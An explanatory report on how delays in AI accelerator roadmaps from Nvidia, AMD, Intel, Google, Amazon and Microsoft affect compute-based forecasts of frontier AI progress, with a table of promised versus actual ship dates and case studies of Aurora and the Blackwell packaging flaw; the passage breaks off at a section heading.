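# Should Delays in the Semiconductor Roadmap Change Forecasts of Frontier AI Progress?

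## How a chip announcement becomes a trained model

Developers train and run the leading AI models on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia, the largest seller, designs graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a contract manufacturer, makes the processors inside both. Chip designers publish roadmaps, which list the dates and specifications of future products. Nvidia plans a new generation every year, with Rubin in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4*.

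Those dates matter outside the chip industry because many forecasts of AI progress start from computing power, or compute. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a 2023 essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calls the availability of compute the most important factor in AI progress. It points out that nobody in 1980 could have paid for the computation that went into GPT-4. It also argues that compute should usually run short before data, the other obvious constraint, because when a developer divides compute well between a bigger model and more training text, the need for text grows only about half as fast as the need for compute. If that is right, a chip delay may well delay models too, by an amount that depends on the steps in between.

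### From announcement to release

A chip announcement settles very little, and it can come almost any length of time before the product. Feynman is on the roadmap about two years ahead, but Nvidia unveiled its H100 accelerator in March 2022 and planned to ship the first systems in the third quarter that year (Smith, 2022, *NVIDIA*, AnandTech).

The first definite milestone is the tape-out, when the designers send a finished chip design to the factory. According to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Set To Finalize First Custom Chip Design This Year*, a tape-out usually costs tens of millions of dollars, and the finished chip takes about six months to arrive. If the chip doesn't work, the engineers have to find the fault and tape out again, which can add another six months. The design work before tape-out tends to take even longer. OpenAI (2026) spent nine months designing Jalapeño,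 a chip for running models that it developed with Broadcom, and believes that no advanced chip of this kind has been designed faster.

Rubin had reached tape-out by August 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taiwan that six new chips had gone to TSMC, and Taipei Times (2025) quoted him as saying that this was Nvidia's first architecture in which every chip was new. The design was not yet final, however. TrendForce's *Jensen Huang Visits Taiwan as Rubin Trial Production Nears* (2025) cited Taiwanese press reports that trial production would start in October, the final design would follow by March 2026, and mass production would begin in the second quarter.

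Test samples come next. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026) reports that all six chips were back from the manufacturers by early January 2026. Company executives told Reuters, in a story that CGTN (2026) carried, that AI firms were already trying them in Nvidia's laboratories. Nvidia sent customers the first samples in February, about six months after Huang's visit to Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers* explains that customers must then qualify the parts, checking that they work reliably with their own hardware and software, before they can prepare to deploy them.

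Mass-producing the chips is slow even when nothing goes wrong. The factory prints many copies of a processor, known as dies, on a disc of silicon called a wafer. ECIA, a trade body for the electronic components industry, says manufacturing takes from 12 weeks to more than six months, and final assembly and testing can add four to eight weeks. The share of dies that work is called the yield. In the methodology for its data on chip components, Epoch AI gives yields of 50 to 85 percent for the most advanced processes, with lower yields for larger dies.

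Working dies go on to advanced packaging, which joins processor dies and memory closely in one package. TSMC calls its family of methods for this CoWoS. The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Each Rubin GPU carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 in an H100. Packaging also has a yield, and a failed package ruins the good dies and memory inside it. With a die yield of 70 percent and a packaging yield of 95 percent, about two thirds of the dies on a wafer end up in a sellable product. Epoch AI assumes that a finished accelerator ships about ten weeks after its wafer is complete and eight weeks after it enters packaging. A flaw that requires new wafers therefore delays shipments by months, even if engineers find the fix quickly.

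The input in shortest supply changes from year to year. Epoch AI estimates that four large designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used 99 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in the first quarter of 2025 and 84 percent by the fourth quarter, after TSMC had expanded. Their share of the world market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from about 66 percent in 2024 to about 90 percent in 2025. They needed only around a tenth of the advanced processor wafers. A memory shortage can therefore delay an AI chip even when its processor works and factories have spare capacity to make it.

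Nvidia sells Rubin mainly as a rack-scale system, a cabinet of accelerators wired to work as one machine. The Vera Rubin NVL72 combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 general-purpose processors and the networking between them (Nvidia, 2026), so the cabinet can't ship until all of these parts are ready.

First shipment and volume ramp are separate events. According to Wccftech, Nvidia planned to ship the first Rubin systems in the third quarter of 2026, raise volume in the fourth and keep raising it through the first half of 2027. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Rubin brought in about $20 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, only about a sixth of Nvidia's sales. By mid-November, racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, according to TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*,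 so the first installations took less than four months. A cluster large enough to train a leading model takes longer and needs a building with enough power and cooling.

The main training run then takes roughly a few months, though developers seldom publish exact timings, and further training and testing add weeks or months before release. Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, illustrates the total lag. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 after training it on a mixture of Blackwell racks, the GB200 NVL72, and chips from the older Hopper family, which includes the H100. GPT-5.3-Codex followed in February 2026, and Nvidia reports that OpenAI trained it entirely on the GB200 racks. By then, most of Nvidia's sales had already moved to the B300, an improved Blackwell chip that made up 63 percent of its unit sales in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

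### What "on track" means, and to whom

Nvidia repeatedly announced "full production" of Rubin in 2026. In the first announcement, on January 5, it also told customers to expect products from its partners in the second half of the year. On May 31 Nvidia (2026) described the platform as "ramping into full production", with production shipments to begin in the fall. In August it said Rubin was "now in full production". In November, after the racks had shipped, Colette Kress, the chief financial officer and interim chief executive, said in Nvidia's results that "our roadmap is on track".

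This could all be true. "Full production" seems to refer to wafers moving through a factory, and a wafer started in January may not become a product until the summer. Nvidia kept its January 5 promise of products in the second half of 2026. But a reader who took "full production" to mean that customers would soon have racks was wrong by most of a year.

Nvidia has also used the same phrase when announcing a delay. In September 2022, with the third quarter nearly over, it declared the H100 in full production but moved the first systems to October. Those systems used the slower of the H100's two versions. The faster version was due later that year, and Nvidia's own DGX machines, normally among the first to ship, were due in the first quarter of 2023. Nvidia said components were not the cause but gave no detailed explanation. The delay was a few weeks or close to half a year, depending on which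 machine a buyer wanted.

Each party is watching a different milestone. Huang, answering reports of Rubin delays in Japan, told journalists that the reports were not true and that the platform was "already in production", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*. His statement was about manufacturing, but a cloud company wants to know when its racks will arrive, and a developer wants to know when enough of them will run together to start training. In February Kress promised production shipments in the second half of 2026, while Tom's Hardware expected customers to deploy the systems in that half or in early 2027. Both could be right, since systems ship before they are deployed. Even "the third quarter" is ambiguous, because Nvidia's ends in late October.

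### Four kinds of slippage

People use "delay" for several events that affect the supply of compute differently. In a date slip, a product reaches a stated milestone later than the maker first promised, as the H100 did in 2022 and Blackwell did in 2024. In a volume slip, the product ships on time but in smaller numbers than planned, perhaps because yields are poor or HBM is scarce. In a specification slip, the product ships with less performance, memory or scale than promised. Sometimes the maker cancels the product, leaving buyers with its predecessor or a rival's chip.

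Date slips get most of the attention, probably because anyone can check a date. Volume slips are much harder to see because designers rarely publish how many chips they planned to make, and outsiders have to estimate even how many they sold. Epoch AI does this partly from revenue. A chip maker can meet its launch date by shipping only a few racks in the promised quarter, though its customers may still have far fewer chips than they need. It can also meet the date by lowering the specification. A record of launch dates alone will therefore miss some of the lost compute, and there is no reason to think it always misses the same amount.

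### From chips to computation

The link between chips and a training run is a simple identity:

training computation = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

A chip's peak speed is the most arithmetic operations it can perform per second. Utilization is the fraction of that speed chips reach in practice. They fall short of the peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data, for one another or for repairs.

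The faster version of the H100 has a peak of about 1,000 trillion (10^15) operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 of these chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 40 percent utilization. The training run then uses 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or roughly 6.2 × 10^25, operations.

A slip in the roadmap can reduce the number of chips, reduce their speed, or delay their arrival. If only 15,000 chips arrive, the same run takes 120 days. If the chips are the slower H100, with a peak of 800 trillion operations per second, it takes about 113 days. A later arrival date changes only the starting day, unless the developer substitutes by buying or keeping older or rival chips. The H100's predecessor, the A100, peaks at 312 trillion operations per second, so 20,000 of them would need 288 days at the same utilization.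 In H100-equivalents, a unit of capacity equal to one H100, each A100 counts as about 0.3.

Progress also depends on algorithms, because better ones reach the same performance with less computation. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The Epoch AI essay cites a 2022 estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu that the compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, had been halving about every nine months. At that rate, the run above, repeated nine months later on the same chips, would be equivalent to 1.2 × 10^26 operations with the older algorithms. The essay warns that a single narrow test probably overstates general progress.

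Algorithms may keep improving while chips are late and partly offset the delay, but Epoch AI also raises the possibility that algorithmic progress depends on compute. Researchers need chips to try out new methods, and some methods help only at large scale. Progress in mathematical solvers and chess engines fits this pattern, with algorithms and hardware contributing about equally. If the same holds for AI training, a shortage of chips slows both factors in effective compute. The essay adopts this view only tentatively.

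Effective compute is still an input. A useful measure of the output, capability, is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. An agent with a four-hour horizon at 50 percent succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. A delay in capability is the extra time before agents reach a given horizon.

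### Two kinds of forecast

Forecasters estimate future compute in two ways. Some extrapolate from what developers actually received, extending past growth in either the compute stock (all the accelerator capacity that a developer or the world has installed at a given time) or the size of the largest training runs. Late chips, poor yields and canceled products already affected that growth, so subtracting a further allowance for delays risks counting them twice.

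Other forecasters add up future supply from announced products and factory plans. They might start with packaging capacity, which industry estimates collected by Epoch AI put at 65,000 to 75,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. They would multiply this by the number of packages on each wafer and the packaging yield to get the number of accelerators, then by the peak speed on the roadmap to get computing capacity. Epoch AI uses similar calculations to reconstruct past production, and it can check those results against sales. Forecasts of future supply can rely only on makers' promises and analysts' guesses, so any optimism in these carries over into the forecast.

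When a chip maker misses a date, a forecast built on launch dates has to change, at least on paper. A forecast built on past deliveries has reason to change only if the new delay is worse than those already in the trend, and judging that requires a record of how late chips have usually been.

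## Promised and actual dates across chip makers

Nobody seems to have published such a record for AI accelerators, so the count below was compiled from chip makers' announcements and press reports. It covers 22 accelerators from six companies. Twenty had a publicly promised date, and six of those arrived late or never arrived.

### The rule and the record

The promised date comes from the chip maker's first public statement that puts customer shipments in a particular quarter or half-year. Some makers only ever gave a year. If a maker postponed shipments to a later year before naming a quarter or half-year, the original year is the promised date.

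The actual date is when the maker first ships production chips to a customer, so test samples don't count. For chips that cloud companies rent out, it is when any customer could first rent one, which excludes invitation-only previews. The slip is the time from the last day of the promised period to the actual date, rounded to the nearest month, with a minimum of one month for a late chip. Counting from the last day favors the makers, since a chip promised for "2024" is on time if it arrives on December 31. A chip that comes early has a slip of zero. The volume column gives the approximate first period of substantial shipments or revenue.

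| Accelerator | Promised for (promise made) | First shipment | First volume | Slip, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | Q3 2017 (May 2017) | Sep 2017 | late 2017 | 0 |
| Nvidia A100 | no date before launch | May 2020 | mid-2020 | – |
| Nvidia H100 | Q3 2022 (Mar 2022) | Oct 2022 | early 2023 | 1 |
| Nvidia H200 | Q2 2024 (Nov 2023) | Q2 2024 | mid-2024 | 0 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | May–Jul 2024 (May 2024) | Nov 2024 | early 2025 | 3 |
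| Nvidia B300 | H2 2025 (Mar 2025) | Jul 2025 | late 2025 | 0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | H2 2026 (Mar 2025) | Q3 2026 | late 2026 | 0 |
| AMD MI250X | 2021 (May 2019) | 2021 | late 2021 | 0 |
| AMD MI300X | H2 2023 (Jan 2023) | Dec 2023 | early 2024 | 0 |
| AMD MI325X | Q4 2024 (Jun 2024) | Q4 2024 | early 2025 | 0 |
| AMD MI355X | H2 2025 (Oct 2024) | Jun 2025 | late 2025 | 0 |
| AMD MI455X (MI450 series) | H2 2026 (Oct 2025) | Q3 2026 | late 2026 | 0 |
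| Intel Ponte Vecchio | 2021 (Nov 2019) | Sep 2022 | 2023 | 9 |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | Q3 2024 (Apr 2024) | Sep 2024 | none reported | 0 |
| Intel Falcon Shores | 2024 (Feb 2022) | never | – | canceled |
| Google TPU v4 | 2021 (May 2021) | May 2022 | not published | 4 |
| Google Trillium | 2024 (May 2024) | Dec 2024 | not published | 0 |
| Google Ironwood | 2025 (Apr 2025) | Nov 2025 | not published | 0 |
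| Amazon Trainium | 2021 (Dec 2020) | Oct 2022 | not published | 9 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024 (Nov 2023) | Dec 2024 | 2025 | 0 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | late 2025 (Dec 2024) | Dec 2025 | 2026 | 0 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | no public date | Jan 2026 | not published | – |

Chip makers missed six of the 20 dated promises, or 30 percent. The median slip across all 20 is zero, and the mean for the 19 chips that shipped is about 1.4 months, but neither figure describes a late chip very well. Five of the six shipped 1, 3, 4, 9 and 9 months late, a median of four months, and Intel canceled the other.

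Some of these entries were hard to classify. Gaudi 3 launched in the last week of its promised quarter, but most buyers had to wait until the next quarter for servers from Intel's partners. Blackwell counts as late only because Huang told investors in May 2024 that production shipments would start in the quarter ending in July. It met Nvidia's March target of "later this year". The three-month delay in the table is consistent with Morales's report at the time, *Nvidia Blackwell GPUs allegedly delayed due to design flaws*, which gave a delay of three months or more. Wu and King (2024), in *Nvidia chip delays risk eroding its AI edge*, attributed the delay to engineering snags.

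### Who slips, and on which promises

The makers with a long record did better. Nvidia, AMD and Google missed three of their 14 dates, by one to four months. Intel and Amazon, which were newer to large AI accelerators, missed three of six, with two nine-month slips and the cancellation. The difference in how often the two groups missed dates could be due to chance. If newcomers were no more likely to miss a date than the others, they would still have at least three of the six misses more than a fifth of the time.

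How far ahead a chip maker promises a date seems to affect the size of a slip more than its likelihood. Of the eleven promises that reached no more than a year ahead, three failed, by one, three and four months. Of the nine that reached further, three also failed: the two nine-month slips and the cancellation. The effect of lead time is hard to separate from that of the vendor's experience, because all three long-range failures came from newer vendors, while the four long-range promises by Nvidia and AMD held.

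A refresh adds memory or a modest improvement to an existing design, so it should be less likely to be late than a new chip. All three refreshes, the H200, the B300 and the MI325X, met their dates, while six of the 17 new designs missed theirs. Three cases are weak evidence, because three chips picked at random from all 20 would all be on time about a third of the time. The MI325X also met its date with less memory than AMD had announced, 256 gigabytes instead of 288.

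### Why engineers report many more delays

The closest thing to a published count of delays covers chips of every kind. Siemens, which sells chip-design software, regularly surveys engineers with Wilson Research Group, and the results are much worse than those in the table. Siemens' *ASIC/IC Verification Results* reports that 67 percent of projects were behind schedule in both the 2007 and 2012 surveys. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* gives 66 percent for another round, and Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* quotes a Siemens executive's more recent figure of 75 percent.

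The surveys also track first-silicon success, the share of projects whose first version back from the factory is good enough to sell. Flaherty gives 32 percent for 2020, 24 percent for 2022 and 14 percent for 2024. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) puts it at 5 percent. A change in how Siemens recruited participants in 2024 may explain some of the longer decline, but the two latest rounds used the same method. The summary of the new round, Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), reports particularly strong participation from people working on processors, GPUs and AI accelerators. That round had 320 participants working on custom chips and 284 on reprogrammable ones, and it found that most projects were behind schedule.

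Two thirds or more of projects run late, but only 30 percent of accelerators miss their public dates. This seems to be mostly because the two figures are measured against different dates. Engineers use an internal plan that starts at the beginning of the design, whereas the public usually hears a date much later. Public dates also tend to cover a half-year or more, which hides small slips. A failed first version doesn't necessarily make a product late either, because experienced companies schedule time for a second.

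If that is right, the 30 percent figure reflects chip makers' announcements more than their engineering. A forecaster working from a leaked internal target or a plan for a chip that its maker hasn't yet designed should expect results closer to the survey figures.

### AMD and the meaning of "on target"

The table shows no delays for AMD, but the company's latest entry was in dispute for most of 2026. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, AMD said that OpenAI would start deploying a gigawatt of MI450-series chips in the second half of 2026 and that Oracle would start with 50,000 of them in the third quarter of that year. The MI455X is the version for AMD's Helios rack.

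In February 2026 The Next Platform (2026), a trade site, reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis was forecasting a much later date. Because of manufacturing delays, SemiAnalysis expected only samples and low-volume production in the second half of the year, with mass production and the first commercial use by the second quarter of 2027. The Next Platform found this perplexing because AMD had reported its results a few weeks earlier without mentioning a delay, and securities law would have required it to disclose one that big. Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays* quotes a post by AMD vice president Anush Elangovan replying to SemiAnalysis: "On target for 2H 2026".

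As with Nvidia's claim of "full production", AMD and SemiAnalysis weren't clearly disagreeing. SemiAnalysis had also forecast some production in the second half of 2026, and HotHardware's *AMD Says Report Of Delayed Instinct MI455X AI Accelerator Launch Is Total* (2026) points out that "shipments" can include early qualification chips.

In July, AMD expected to ship the first Helios racks by the end of the third quarter (The Straits Times, *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*, 2026). OpenAI expected its own racks to come online from the fourth quarter, according to AMD (2026). SemiAnalysis was still unimpressed, and the subtitle of its *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) refers to "Production Ramp Hell".

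AMD then did what it had said it would. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts in November that the MI455X had shipped in volume during the third quarter and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle were running their models on their first racks. Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, adds that Su expected deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter. SemiAnalysis therefore looks several months too pessimistic about first use. It could still be partly right about the ramp, since AMD hasn't published how many racks it planned to ship by now.

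### Chips that cloud companies make for themselves

The statistics don't include Microsoft, although its Braga chip, later sold as the Maia 200, had a well-documented delay. Reuters' *Microsoft's next-gen AI chip production delayed to 2026, The Information reports* (2025) relayed an account from three people involved in the chip that mass production had slipped by at least six months, from 2025 to 2026. Microsoft had hoped to have Braga in its data centers in 2025, and Reuters lists unexpected design changes, too few staff and high turnover among the causes of the delay. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Braga AI chip faces six-month delay, trails Nvidia's Blackwell* describes late requests for new features, which made the chip unstable, and management's decision to freeze the design despite internal concerns.

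Bloomberg's *Microsoft's Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026) reports that the Maia 200 reached a data center in Iowa in January 2026, with Phoenix next. It wasn't yet clear when Azure customers could use it. The chip was therefore at least six months behind the internal schedule and about a month behind the hope of using it in 2025, but it missed no publicly announced date.

Microsoft presented its next chip, the Maia 300, in October 2026 (Borkar and Dighe, 2026, *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture*). *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* (Peddie, 2026) reports a rollout in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Inside the AI accelerator arms race*, a survey of roadmaps from late 2025, had placed the chip in the same year under its code name, Clea.

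Microsoft's troubles fit a wider pattern. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* finds that first-silicon success has fallen especially sharply among companies that used to buy chips and now design them, including the big cloud companies. Amazon's record suggests that such companies improve with experience. In December 2020, Amazon announced its first training chip, Trainium, for 2021. It opened an invitation-only preview in November 2021 but didn't make the chip generally available until October 2022. Trainium2 and Trainium3 were each just on time, arriving in December of the promised year.

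Google's one slip differs from the others because it delayed cloud customers but doesn't seem to have delayed Google's own models. In May 2021, Google told cloud customers they would get the TPU v4 that year. They got a public preview in May 2022, which is the four-month delay in the table. By then Google had already published PaLM, a leading language model of its day, which it had trained on 6,144 of those chips. Frontier developers that make their own chips will often avoid delays that affect cloud customers.

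### Intel's factories

Intel has the worst record in the table, and much of the trouble started with its manufacturing. Until recently Intel made nearly all its important chips in its own factories, so a late manufacturing process delayed every chip designed for it. Chip makers name each generation of their process in nanometers (nm), although the numbers no longer measure any particular part of the chip. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area.

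Intel planned to produce chips on its 10 nm process in 2016. It moved the date to 2017, then 2018, then 2019, when laptop processors shipped in quantity. Server processors followed in April 2021. In July 2020, Intel told investors that yields on the next process, 7 nm, were about 12 months behind its target. The first processor on that process, by then renamed Intel 4, went on sale in December 2023.

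TSMC's 3 nm process had a mild version of the same problem. TSMC had promised volume production in the second half of 2022 and announced it on December 29, so the slip is zero by the rule in the table. But in 2021 TSMC had acknowledged that the process would come three to four months later than the pace of earlier generations implied.

Delays to 3 nm barely affected AI accelerators. Apple took the first 3 nm chips for its phones in 2023, while Nvidia kept Blackwell on an older process. Tom's Hardware lists Google's Ironwood (2025) and Nvidia's Rubin (2026) among the accelerators on 3 nm. Accelerator designers adopt a new process two or three years after phone makers, which gives TSMC time to fix problems on other customers' chips first. Intel had planned the opposite, choosing Ponte Vecchio, an enormous GPU for supercomputers, as its lead product for 7 nm.

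### How the delays reached Aurora

Argonne National Laboratory was the customer waiting for Ponte Vecchio. The US Department of Energy had ordered a supercomputer called Aurora for Argonne in April 2015, with Intel as the main contractor. The machine was to arrive in 2018 and run at 180 petaflops (180 × 10^15 operations per second). It depended on Knights Hill, a processor that Intel planned to make on its 10 nm process.

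In 2017, with 10 nm already well behind schedule, Intel canceled Knights Hill. It presented the cancellation as a switch to a design better suited to much larger machines, and the government did rewrite its order for a larger machine. The new Aurora was due in 2021 and would be the first American computer to reach an exaflop, or 1,000 petaflops. Each node would have six Ponte Vecchio GPUs and two of Intel's upcoming Sapphire Rapids server processors.

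After the 7 nm announcement of July 2020, Intel moved Ponte Vecchio's main computing dies to TSMC's 5 nm process. The chip no longer had to wait for Intel's own process, but moving a design between manufacturers requires engineers to redo its physical layout for the new factory's rules. Ponte Vecchio was also unusually hard to assemble because it combined 47 active dies from several different processes in one package. Its companion processor, Sapphire Rapids, was late as well. Intel had promised it for 2021 and launched it in January 2023, so it would have held up Ponte Vecchio even if the GPU had been ready on time.

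Intel announced in September 2022 that it was shipping nodes with Ponte Vecchio GPUs to Argonne for the Aurora supercomputer. The last of the 10,624 nodes was installed in June 2023, bringing the total to 63,744 GPUs. In November 2023, about half of Aurora ran the standard supercomputing test at 585 petaflops. Aurora passed one exaflop in May 2024, and Argonne opened it to researchers in general in January 2025.

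Aurora's chip slipped nine months, but the machine was completed 18 months late, counting from the end of 2021, and the test result came almost two and a half years after that date. AMD delivered its MI250X chips for Frontier, a rival machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in 2021, as promised. Frontier passed an exaflop in May 2022, less than a year after deliveries began, while Aurora took about 20 months from its first nodes to pass an exaflop. A record of launch dates would show only a nine-month difference between the two GPUs.

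The Aurora that Argonne got has more than ten times the peak speed of the one it ordered in 2015. But scientists who had planned on a large new computer in 2018 had no version of Aurora for the next four years.

### What the record misses

With only twenty cases, the true failure rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 15 and 52 percent (a 95 percent interval), even if the cases were independent. The real uncertainty is wider because most of these chips go through the same TSMC factories and packaging lines.

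The choice of which promised date to use affects the failure count about as much as the choice of which chips to include. Using each maker's first date, however vague, would make Blackwell on time and lower the count from six failures in 20 to five. Under the original rule, adding the Maia 200, based on its leaked target, would make it seven in 21. Also adding two Intel chips, Knights Hill and Rialto Bridge, would raise it to nine in 23, or 39 percent. Rialto Bridge, an improved Ponte Vecchio that Intel announced in 2022 and canceled in 2023, would be the only failure among refreshes.

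Canceled chips are easy to leave out of records because they never get an actual date. A table of shipped products would have omitted Intel's Falcon Shores and made the company's record look better. Intel first promised the chip for 2024, moved it to 2025, and in January 2025 decided not to sell it. Tom's Hardware reported later that year that Intel would use Falcon Shores mainly for internal development and that its next GPU for general sale, Jaguar Shores, was due in 2027. Customers who had planned on an Intel AI GPU in 2024 therefore faced a wait of more than two years, far longer than any delay in the slip column.

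Shorter delays don't show up when the promised date is vague. Only six of the 20 promises named a particular quarter, and makers missed two of those six. Amazon promised Trainium2 for 2024 and released it that December, so it counts as having no delay, but a buyer who had reasonably read "2024" as the middle of the year waited five extra months. Measured from the middle of the year in the same way, Ponte Vecchio's delay grows from nine months to 15.

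A change of name can also hide a delay. In October 2023 The Next Platform reported on a new Nvidia roadmap that gave no clear date for Blackwell and listed a later generation, labeled only "X", for 2025. The site had expected Blackwell in the spring of 2024 and suspected that Nvidia had drawn the chart partly to cover for a delay. No generation named X appeared. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* shows that by March 2025 Nvidia planned to release the B300, a refresh, in 2025 and its next new architecture, Rubin, in 2026. If X was an early label for Rubin, then Rubin came six to nine months late. Nvidia hasn't said whether it was, and the table lists Rubin as on time because it tracks products by name. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* likewise described Rubin in 2026 as ready for volume shipments "as planned", which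 is true of the plan made in 2025.

The same 2023 chart shows why roadmaps are not a reliable record of past launches. It put the A100 in 2021 and the H100 in 2023, each a year after the real launch. One reader suggested that Nvidia was using its fiscal years, which run ahead of the calendar, but the site's editor didn't think that fit the other entries. Press compilations can also mislead. The Tom's Hardware survey lists the H200 and Trainium2 under 2023, when their makers announced them, although customers didn't get either until 2024.

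Some chip makers don't promise a date, as with Nvidia's A100 and Microsoft's Maia 200. A company that doubts its schedule has reason not to announce it, so the dates companies do announce are probably the ones they are more likely to meet.

Accelerators are also only one part of a working system. The Next Platform noted in 2023 that Nvidia's 800-gigabit networking was about a year behind what the company had told the site in 2020, a delay that a count of late GPUs leaves out. Launch dates also don't show volume. Intel launched Gaudi 3 on schedule, then conceded a month later that it would miss its target of $500 million in Gaudi sales for 2024, mainly because customers were slow to adopt it. Rubin also counts as having no delay, yet I-Connect007's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* reports that TrendForce cut its forecast of Rubin's share of Nvidia's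 high-end shipments in 2026 from 29 to 22 percent.

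## The Blackwell delay of 2024 and 2025

Blackwell counts as three months late in that record, measured from the end of July 2024 to the first production shipments in November. Customers waited longer for its rack-scale version, the GB200 NVL72, which Nvidia didn't deliver in large numbers until the spring of 2025. The delay is more fully documented in public than any other AI chip delay, partly because Nvidia's chief executive eventually admitted the fault.

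### From the promise to the admission

Nvidia unveiled Blackwell in March 2024. On the company's results call in May, Huang promised that shipments would start in the second quarter and ramp up in the third, according to the business site Quartz. He also promised that customers would have data centers running on Blackwell in the fourth, according to CIO Dive, a trade publication. These were Nvidia's fiscal quarters, so the second ended on July 28.

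By that date Nvidia had shipped only samples. A few days later The Information, a technology news site, reported that design flaws would delay the chips by three months or more, citing two people who helped produce the chip and its servers. According to the report, as summarized in *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024), Nvidia had told Microsoft about the delay that week, and large shipments were unlikely before the first quarter of 2025. An Nvidia spokesperson responded that production was "on track to ramp" later in the year.

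In its quarterly results on August 28, Nvidia said that it had changed the mask for the Blackwell GPU "to improve production yield" and that the production ramp would begin in its fourth quarter, which ran from late October to late January. It didn't call this a delay. Fortune (2024) described the new date as consistent with earlier plans to ship in the second half of the year, though at the late end.

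Huang was blunter in October, at the launch of a supercomputer in Denmark. Reuters' *Nvidia's design flaw with Blackwell AI chips now fixed, says CEO Huang* (2024) quotes him as saying that the chip worked but had a low yield because of a design flaw, and that "It was 100% Nvidia's fault". He dismissed reports of tension with TSMC as "fake news" and credited TSMC with helping Nvidia recover.

On November 20 Nvidia reported that the new mask had improved yields and that production shipments were scheduled to begin that quarter. Kress told analysts that day that Blackwell was already "in full production", according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). Nvidia had sent customers 13,000 sample GPUs in the previous quarter, enough to fill about 180 racks, so some developers could test their software on Blackwell well before they could buy it in quantity.

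### Two dies in one package

The machines that print circuits onto wafers can expose only about 26 by 33 millimeters at a time, which sets the largest practical size for a die. Nvidia wanted a bigger GPU, so it put two dies side by side and connected them closely enough to work as one. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), based on a chip taken from a commercial server, reports two dies of nearly the maximum size and eight stacks of HBM3E memory, joined by TSMC's CoWoS-L packaging.

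Earlier Nvidia accelerators used an older method, CoWoS-S, which places the dies and memory on a single thin slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024), a SemiAnalysis article, explains that the slab can't grow much beyond three and a half times the maximum die size, because thin silicon is brittle and large pieces are hard to handle. CoWoS-L replaces most of the slab with a kind of plastic and embeds small silicon bridges where the wiring has to be densest. The bridges between Blackwell's two processor dies carry 10 terabytes of data per second, so TSMC has to place them very precisely. Blackwell was the first high-volume product to use CoWoS-L.

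According to Patel and colleagues, one problem was that these materials expand by different amounts when heated. Silicon typically lengthens by about 3 parts per million for each degree Celsius, and organic packaging materials by perhaps 12. When a package cools by 200 degrees after soldering, a 50-millimeter strip of silicon shrinks by 0.03 millimeters and an organic strip of the same length by 0.12. The 0.09-millimeter difference is more than the spacing between the finest connections. Since the layers are stuck together and can't slide, the package bends, and some connections can crack or fail to form.

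Nvidia has never confirmed this explanation, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia partners indirectly confirm Blackwell B200 GPU delay* points out. It also hasn't confirmed two rumors that SemiAnalysis passed on, that Nvidia had to redesign the bridges and that it had to redesign the GPU's top metal layers and the bumps that connect the die to the package. Nvidia has confirmed only that a flaw in its own design lowered the yield and that a new GPU mask raised it.

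Changing the GPU mask can't alter a separate bridge, so the official account supports the rumor about metal layers and leaves the one about bridges open. The metal layers and the warping could well be connected, but this is an inference from the fact that the top of the die meets the package and takes the strain. Several news outlets repeated the warping story, but at least two took it from SemiAnalysis, so the number of reports adds little evidence.

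### Why a new mask costs months

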